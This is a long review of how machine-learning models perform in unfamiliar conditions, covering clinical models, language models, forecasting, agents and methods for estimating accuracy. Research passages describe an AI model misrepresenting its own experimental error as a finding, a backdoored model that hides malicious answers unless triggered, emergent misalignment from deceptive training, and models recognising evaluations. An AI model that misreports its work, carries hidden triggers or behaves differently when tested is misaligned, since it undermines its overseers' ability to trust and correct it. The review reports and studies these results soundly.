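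Yesil emphasizes the third of women with the highest blood glucose, among whom AUROC was only 0.581. The model also flagged two thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk. These results are a reason for caution, but the group contained only about 127 women, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732. Looking only at women with high glucose also makes the patients more alike in a measurement the model uses, which alone can lower AUROC.

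Performance in Nigeria depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on one public collection kept an AUROC of 0.920 there, while those trained on another fell to 0.816. Simpler models and recalibration also preserved performance better than the complex combination of algorithms in the table. All of the models were new to Nigeria, so no one could have used that fact alone to predict which would do well.

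### Which models get tested

These reviews include only models that someone chose to test and whose results someone published. Other models may do better or worse.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the untested intensive-care models would lose more performance at new hospitals than the tested ones. Researchers who plan an external test may take more care from the start to build a model that will pass it. Published results could also overstate how well models perform at new hospitals if researchers are less willing to publish disappointing ones. Kelly and colleagues consider this possible in radiology because so many studies reported high performance on both familiar and external data. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it in intensive care. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model can never be validated once and for all, and that some journals worsen selective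 reporting by requiring an external validation. Authors can meet this requirement by reporting one hospital where the model did well.

Several of the Parkinson's studies tested a model on outside data but reported only its score on familiar data, or did not report the two separately. Readers of those papers cannot tell whether the model performed worse on the outside data.

Of the 84 externally validated intensive-care studies, 70 used one or both of two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used only these. MIMIC comes from a single hospital. The average fall of 0.037 therefore largely measures how models perform when moved between a few American databases, and it may be a poor guide to how they would perform at a hospital in Germany or Nigeria. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend testing a model intended for Germany at a range of German hospitals.

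Reusing the same databases does not always distort an average. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis of sepsis models with only one study from each public database, which left 22 of the 34 studies. The average AUROC rose only from 0.913 to 0.923, and the prediction interval was almost as wide as before.

Other flaws exaggerate the drop in performance. If a model's original score was too high through luck or because the same patients appeared in both training and testing, some of the apparent loss at a new hospital only corrects that score. Models like the one for hip fractures, which relied on how the hospital handled its patients, had original scores that were accurate there but depended on local circumstances. An average drop combines both kinds of loss with the effects of changes in patient mix. Some of these influences make the average too large and others make it too small, so the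 reviews alone are not enough to tell whether a typical untested model would lose more or less than the tested ones did.

Most of the evidence also concerns how well models rank patients by risk, which AUROC measures. Van Calster and colleagues observe that calibration is typically more vulnerable than AUROC to changes of place and time. Yet many studies do not measure calibration, including all 29 of the lupus studies. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, the model whose AUROC held up best on later patients, at 0.78, was poorly calibrated.

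## Language models and agents in unfamiliar tasks and situations

People use language models for so many tasks that a new condition can be almost anything: a puzzle with unusual rules, a longer problem than usual, or a job that takes a person several days. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so researchers often cannot tell whether it included a given task. One way around this is to make controlled changes to a task that models do well.

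### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the reasoning the same. One task was two-digit addition in base nine instead of base ten. In base ten, 35 + 27 is 62, but in base nine the digits stop at 8, so 5 + 7 makes one nine and three units, and the answer is 63. A model that has learned to add column by column and carry should do about equally well in both bases, but one that mostly remembers base-ten sums should do worse in base nine. Other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

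A model might also fail because it overlooked the new rule. The researchers therefore added simple checks, such as asking which number follows a given one in base nine (20 follows 18). If a model passes the check but gets the sums wrong, it probably understood the rule but cannot apply it reliably.

GPT-4 and three other models of the time scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially below their scores on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules. The network trained on Waterbirds had similarly learned something about both the birds and the backgrounds.

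The altered rules were unusual, but they may have appeared in the training data. Programmers often use base eight and base sixteen, for instance. A lower score also does not show that a model cannot reason, because a person who has added in base ten since childhood would probably make more mistakes in base nine too.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made longer versions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows five of the 25 models. The two o1 models are early reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

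| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. Even o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be chance, because a score of 96% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about four points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the change was statistically significant for most models. Ivanova and colleagues objected that this finding relied on the wrong test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not significant under their critics' assumptions.

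The irrelevant clauses hurt performance far more. In one question, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The models seem to be using a shortcut. School problems rarely include a number that the solution does not use, so a rule that uses every number works well until a problem includes an irrelevant one. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause usually did not help, though it helped some of the weaker models a lot.

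Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models match patterns instead of reasoning formally, but the large differences between models in their own results are a reason for caution. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 points compared with the versions that had only new names and numbers, but it lowered o1-preview's by about 15. o1-preview also kept its accuracy when the added clauses did matter. All the models tested are now more than two years old.

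### Longer problems

Length generalisation is the ability to solve problems longer than those in the training data. A model can solve shorter problems without having this ability. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it improved slightly on other problems of that length but got worse on problems with two extra clauses.

A Transformer trained to add short numbers may fail on longer ones, even though the steps are the same, because it has never had to work out which digits belong in the same column at the later positions. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks on numbers of up to 40 digits. They added a marker to each digit to show its column, and had the network write the answer from right to left so that it would work out each carry before needing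 it. Their best networks could then add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but networks that differed only in their random seed varied widely on the long sums. This is another case of underspecification, since the short sums did not determine what a network would do with long ones.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on longer problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the researchers told them the method.

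This may be weak evidence of whether the models understood the puzzle. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks in 97% of attempts but with ten disks in only 36%, because ten disks require many more moves. Critics also pointed out that the list of moves for a large stack can be longer than a model is allowed to write, and that models could write a short program that produces the list. The program would be enough for a user who needs the list, but the same model can pass or fail on a large stack depending on which form of answer the test accepts.

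### New combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) tested it by training networks to translate commands in an artificial language, such as "walk twice" and "run left", into sequences of actions. In the training data, "jump" appeared only on its own, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice" immediately, but the best network correctly translated only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump".

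Five years later, the same researchers largely solved this problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they changed what the words meant from one exercise to the next and gave the network a few examples each time. Memorising one meaning for "jump" no longer helped, so the network had to learn how to combine whatever meanings it was given. Its error rate on the new combinations with "jump" fell below 1%, but it still failed when a command required a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

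### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. The first two versions consist of grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning.

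OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. The chart may therefore exaggerate how much the model itself improved. The score can still measure the performance of the whole system, as long as the system customers get also preserves its reasoning.

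The result is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules for itself. But the games are alike in that each has a few possible actions, quick feedback and a definite way to win. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence.

A game can also be new in a weaker sense, when each playthrough is a new case from a familiar distribution. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game. The game generates each run at random, so a model will rarely play the same run twice, but every run draws on the same collection of cards and enemies.

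### Forecasting later events

Questions about the future solve one problem with certainty. If an event happens after a model's training ends, the training data cannot contain the answer. (The model may still find useful information if it can search the web.)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of the ten best programs competed against a team of ten professionals. The table shows the programs' average score per question relative to the professionals', where 0 means the teams did equally well.

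| Season | Programs' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though this does not prove that the teams were equally good. The choice of programs mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals still each did better than every program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion, using another test, about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

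These results rule out the possibility that the models merely recalled the answers, but they do not show that the models can forecast in an unfamiliar kind of situation. A typical Metaculus question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Tesla had published such figures for years, so a forecaster could start from those and adjust for recent news. A forecaster would have much less to start from if the question were how a country would respond to a kind of weapon that had never existed before.

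Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some ForecastBench questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from climate records or sports databases, and are unlike the new geopolitical situations that clients ask about. It also notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, so a model might score well by copying what human traders believe. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, researchers could test its objection by scoring models separately on questions that have no close precedent and no market price.

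### A conjecture nobody had settled

Mathematics is a harder test, because a model can face a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. On a cube, which has six faces, three edges are always enough. According to the conjecture, the number of edges needed in any number of dimensions is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of faces, so it never grows exponentially. In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof that its AI had found. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) discusses the result. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof.

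No solution existed for the model to copy, and Lean would have rejected anything that merely resembled a proof. The result therefore refutes the idea that a language model can only repeat answers from its training data.

Two features of mathematics make success easier to achieve there than in many other new conditions. First, the rules of logic are the same in an unsolved problem as in a textbook exercise, so a valid step stays valid. In the terms used earlier, the inputs change but the correct labels do not. Second, a model needs to find a proof only once. If it produces a correct proof in one attempt out of 100 and a checker rejects the other 99, the problem is solved. A system that diagnoses one patient in 100 correctly is useless, because a doctor has no such checker and each patient needs an answer. Published solutions do not show how many other problems a model tried and failed to solve.

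### Real work at a research institute

Most jobs have no automatic checker. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart report that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not enough for Epoch to accept the work.

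The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

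In a further round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results measure the quality of the models' work more than how they handle novelty. Making charts and planning experiments are familiar activities for a language model, and Epoch did not compare each task with a more familiar version, so the results cannot show how much of the shortfall came from unfamiliarity. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the average is a little less favourable to the models than it would be across all of the institute's work.

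In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test involved only one technique, and the comparison was demanding because it used a human technique already known to work and left out the human ideas that failed. But the result suggests that a model able to settle a famous conjecture can still do poorly at open-ended research, where it must decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

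### Skill that carries over without its goal

An agent can fail in a new condition by doing its task badly or by competently doing the wrong task. Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

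The agent still moved skilfully through the new levels but often ignored the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned exactly the same rewards in training, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over the other. A classifier that learns the background instead of the animal fails for the same reason, and the remedy is similar. The agent ignored the coin much less often when a small share of its training levels had the coin in other places.

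More general competence does not prevent this kind of failure and can make it worse, because an agent that can overcome unfamiliar obstacles will get further with the wrong goal than one that fails at the first obstacle. A test that measured only how far the character travelled would give the more competent agent an excellent score.

### How far trained behaviour spreads

Developers train language models to be honest and helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, using a limited set of examples. They depend on the models behaving the same way in situations the examples leave out. Experiments have found that trained behaviour sometimes carries over to more situations than expected and sometimes to fewer.

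In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to do one harmful thing can make it behave harmfully in other situations. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user about the security flaws. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original model gave none on the selected questions.

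A comparison model trained on the same flawed code did not change in this way when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone cannot have caused the change. The two sets of examples differed in whether the assistant was deceiving the user, and the first model seems to have learned something general from the deception.

Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to quite different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic ran on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test where it had to act in fictional dilemmas rather than give advice. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the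 test would have thought both methods worked.

Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement and not the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team with direct access to the models. It is also compatible with the successes Kutasov and colleagues describe, since they too found that some training methods did not generalize.

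The subject matter of the training examples is therefore a poor predictor of how far a behaviour will spread. Training on examples about code changed conversations about other things, while training on examples that closely resembled a test changed little outside that test. Developers have to measure the spread in situations that differ from the examples.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a convenient opportunity to misbehave, and may behave differently as a result. Ordinary use, which lacks those signs, then remains partly untested no matter how many tests the developers run.

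Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present but seemed normal otherwise, so testers who did not know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

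Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested, its rate of misbehaviour in similar cases is very probably below 0.3%. But if its behaviour might depend on that suspicion, and it suspected a test in 960 of the cases, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not suspect one. Forty cases without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate as high as 7%.

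If a model often identifies situations as likely tests, its good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. This is not evidence of hidden misbehaviour, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it identifies a situation as a test. Testers can partly correct the problem by building test cases from records of real use, which contain fewer signs of a test.

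## Estimating performance in a new condition without labelled tests

A hospital often has thousands of X-rays that nobody has yet checked against a correct diagnosis. Its staff can run a new model on these images, but they cannot count its mistakes. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate accuracy from such unlabelled cases. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these methods commonly assume that only the inputs have changed (covariate shift).

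### Counting confident answers

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new cases. But neural networks are often overconfident in new conditions, so this estimate tends to be too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence instead. It has three steps:

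1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled, held-out cases from the familiar condition.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these cases above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new condition. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 familiar X-rays correctly, and its confidence is above 0.70 on 900 of them. If its confidence is above 0.70 on 820 of 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 82%. Some answers above the threshold can be wrong, and some of the others can be right. These two groups are equal in number on the familiar X-rays, and the estimate is accurate if they are also equal at the new hospital.

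For natural changes to ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs, the best version of this method was wrong by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The errors were much larger when the new images showed kinds of animal or object missing from the training data, such as when a network that learned "bear" from some species is tested on another. On one collection of animal images, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar kinds and 11.4 for new ones.

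Shortcuts can also make the method inaccurate. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the best rule for the training data always follows the background. Its confidence is 99% when the animal's shape and the background indicate the same answer and 83% when they conflict. If the backgrounds are reversed, conflicts become more common, so average confidence falls from 95% to 86%, but accuracy falls to 5%. Using a threshold hardly helps, because even the lower confidence is fairly high. The estimate is then 83% if ties at the threshold are broken at random.

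Garg and colleagues prove that their method can correctly estimate performance as a spurious correlation changes in a simpler case, where another feature always indicates the right label and its distribution within each class stays the same. Low-confidence cases then increase at the same rate as mistakes. The cow example is not such a case because the animal's shape is misleading in 20% of the photographs.

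### Agreement between models

Another method uses accuracy on the line, the nearly linear relation between models' accuracies in familiar and new conditions. Finding that line normally requires labelled cases from the new condition. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows almost the same one:

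Φ⁻¹(agreement_OOD) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement_ID) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform used for accuracy on the line, a is the slope, and b is the intercept. For example, a hospital with three networks could compare their answers on familiar and new X-rays.

| Pair of networks | Agreement on familiar X-rays | On the probit scale | Agreement on new X-rays | On the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 84.1% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 0.60 |
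| **A and C** | 88.5% | 1.20 | 77.6% | 0.76 |
| **B and C** | 93.3% | 1.50 | 84.1% | 1.00 |

From the top row to the bottom row, agreement rises by 0.50 on the familiar X-rays and by 0.40 on the new ones, so the slope is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The intercept is 0.60 − 0.8 × 1.00 = −0.20. In labelled tests, network A is 91.9% accurate on familiar X-rays, which is 1.40 on the probit scale. Its estimated value on the new X-rays is 0.8 × 1.40 − 0.20 = 0.92, or an accuracy of 82.1%.

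Baek and colleagues obtained better estimates by also using each network's agreement with the others. The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

| New condition | Agreement method | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Small photographs with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
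| Newly collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 |

For the shifts in the last two rows, accuracy does not closely follow a line. Neither does agreement, which can be checked without labels. On Camelyon17, for example, the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. A hospital that saw such scattered agreement points would have reason not to rely on the estimate. It also would not need many separate models, because versions saved during a single training run gave estimates nearly as good.

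The warning can fail, because researchers have observed the link between agreement and accuracy in many collections, but it is not guaranteed to hold. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. Two networks that both classify by background will agree on every photograph of a cow or camel, even when the backgrounds are misleading. The paper proposes using a separate, large pretrained model as an outside reference, which generally gave better estimates. But this can reveal a mistake only if the outside model does not make the same one.

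### A comparison of ten methods

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Besides average thresholded confidence and agreement, they tested methods based on:

- the change in average confidence between familiar and new cases
- the size and spread of the model's outputs (three methods)
- how clearly the model's internal features separate into groups
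- whether an answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered
- how closely the mix of predicted labels matches the mix of true labels in the familiar data (two methods)

Yu, Li and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies. A score of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and a negative score means it tended to place worse models higher. A method could therefore score 1 while overestimating every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. They called a method effective on a dataset if it scored above 0.7.

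The table shows three of the methods that did best overall, on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Altered images | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| Photographs with new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0 |
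| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

The methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most. They did worst on the three datasets that each test a single subgroup affected by a strong spurious correlation. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models therefore tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence misses these mistakes.

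To check whether the methods fail on subgroups in general, Yu and colleagues applied five of them separately to each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These subgroups have no strong spurious correlation, and the average score for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

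The two methods based on the mix of predicted labels probably also failed for another reason. They scored −0.96 and −0.88 on waterbirds on land, where every correct answer is "waterbird". These methods would rate a perfect model poorly because it would predict only waterbirds, instead of the familiar mix of landbirds and waterbirds. Spurious correlations remain the better general explanation, because most of the other methods also did badly even though they do not compare label mixes.

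### The same inputs with different labels

No improvement can make these methods work for every shift, because two conditions can have identical inputs but different labels. Suppose a model reports pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow on an X-ray. At the familiar hospital, 200 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Of these, 160 have a shadow, as do 80 of the 800 healthy patients. The model misses 40 sick patients and wrongly flags 80 healthy ones, an error rate of 12%.

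At a new hospital, 450 of every 1,000 X-rays show a shadow. At least three explanations fit.

| Why there are more shadows | Patients with a shadow who are sick | The model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is more common but looks the same (label shift) | 400 of 450 | 15% |
| A shadow means the same as before (covariate shift) | 300 of 450 | 18% |
| The scanner adds marks that look like shadows | 160 of 450 | 33% |

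The X-rays are the same in all three cases, so the model's answers and confidence are the same too. Even with more unlabelled X-rays, any method that uses only this information will give the same estimate for all three cases, and that estimate can be right for at most one of them.

Garg and colleagues prove that someone who knows everything about the familiar cases and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if their assumptions also determine how the labels depend on those inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the new condition.

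An estimate can still be useful if the assumption behind it is well supported, and people can often check that assumption using information that is not in the images. For instance, if the new hospital uses the same model of scanner and treats mostly emergency patients, label shift is a more plausible explanation than marks from the scanner.

### Distance from the training data

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether climate emulators lose more accuracy the further a new condition is from their training data. These emulators are machine-learning models that imitate climate simulations, which are slow and take a lot of computing power. Scientists want to use them for future climates, for which no observations exist yet.

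The researchers divided a ten-year simulation into four seasons and four regions. They trained seven types of network on each season in each region, with three random seeds each, which gave 7 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 336 models. They then tested each model on the other three seasons in its region, making 1,008 out-of-distribution tests.

Some seasons are harder to predict than others for any model. To allow for this, they divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the test season itself. If a winter model has an error of 6 in summer and a summer model has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5. They measured the difference between seasons by the energy distance:

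2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are random states of the atmosphere from one season, Y and Y′ are random states from the other, and E is an average. The distance is zero only if the two seasons have the same distribution.

On average, the error ratio rose with distance in every region and for every type of network. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.57 in the four regions, so a straight-line fit on distance explained only about a fifth to a third of the variation. For models trained on September to November, the correlation was 0.21. Distance therefore predicts the average loss over many models and seasons reasonably well, but it is a poor predictor of the loss for a particular model and season.

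A model can perform better in a condition that is farther from its training data, partly because an overall distance includes differences that do not matter for the task. Models trained on December to February predicted surface radiation better in March to May than in September to November, although March to May was farther away overall. Much of the difference in accuracy came from predictions of the radiation emitted downwards by the atmosphere, which depends mainly on temperature and humidity. Both were closer to their December-to-February values in March to May than in September to November.

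In some cases the ratio was below 1. When tested on June to August, models trained on September to November predicted certain changes in cloud better than models trained on June to August did. The September-to-November data covered most of the June-to-August range and extended beyond it, so they were better training data even for June to August.

A model that loses little accuracy in a new condition can also be less accurate there than one that loses more. For radiation, a simple physical model with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but Stanley-Clamp and colleagues report that an ordinary network trained for the same task was still more accurate in every season.

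They also tried a change of season as a stand-in for climate change. They trained 200 small networks to predict rainfall and compared how well each did in an unfamiliar season with how well it did when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of the four regions, networks that did better in one test generally did better in the other. Developers who cannot test the condition they care about may therefore learn something by testing on a related change for which they have labels.

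### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also check inputs one at a time while a system is running. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One common score is based on how low the model's confidence is, and another on the distance between the model's internal features for the input and those for the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe how such a monitor can warn that an autonomous system has left the conditions its safety case covers. The system can then act to reduce the risk, for example by slowing down.

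An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but the model may still classify them correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that even a perfect detector would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. Suppose a car's camera system misclassifies 5% of 9,000 familiar images and 20% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would reject 800 images that the system classifies correctly and accept 450 that it misclassifies.

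| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector raises an alarm (unfamiliar)** | 800 | 200 |
| **Detector stays silent (familiar)** | 8,550 | 450 |

Four out of five of the detector's alarms are for correct answers, and it misses more than two thirds of the mistakes. It is still useful for choosing which images to check first when people don't have time to check them all, because an answer with an alarm is four times as likely to be wrong.

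Real detectors also make mistakes in recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of them detect unusual internal features or low confidence instead. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and these may be the same for a familiar object and a new one. For example, a network that has learned to tell cars from bicycles by counting wheels might have ordinary features and high confidence for a motorcycle. The detector would then not flag the motorcycle, even though the network was never trained on one.

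Users most need to know when a system's answer is wrong, but researchers often do not test how well a method detects this. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) observes that most work on shift detectors aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but tests only whether the detectors notice a shift. Other methods try to predict directly whether an answer is correct. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom evaluated shift detection and error prediction together on a realistic mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

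### Small labelled samples

A modest number of labels can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy when no amount of unlabelled data would be. If a new hospital diagnoses 100 randomly chosen patients and the model is right about 85 of them, its accuracy on such patients is probably between 77% and 91% (a 95% confidence interval). With 340 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 81% to 88%. These ranges hold however the new hospital differs from the one where the model was trained, as long as the sample is random and the diagnoses are correct.

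Labels are even more useful when people choose which cases to label. In the pneumonia example, the three explanations imply that 89%, 67% or 36% of the patients with a shadow are sick. Diagnosing 50 of those patients would usually show which explanation is right.

Small samples are much less useful for estimating how often rare failures happen. A system that makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases could still make them 1% of the time, which would be far too often for a car that meets thousands of pedestrians.

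### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, a system runs in its intended setting without affecting decisions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes the procedure for hospitals. The model makes predictions from live data, staff do not see them, and the clinical team later compares them with what happened. The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a team that wants to observe 100 cases needs about 5,000 patients, plus time for the last outcomes to occur.

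Some silent trials have revealed serious failures. *The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting obstructed kidneys had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out cases. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as obstructed. No patient's care depended on these predictions, and the developers used the results to improve the model.

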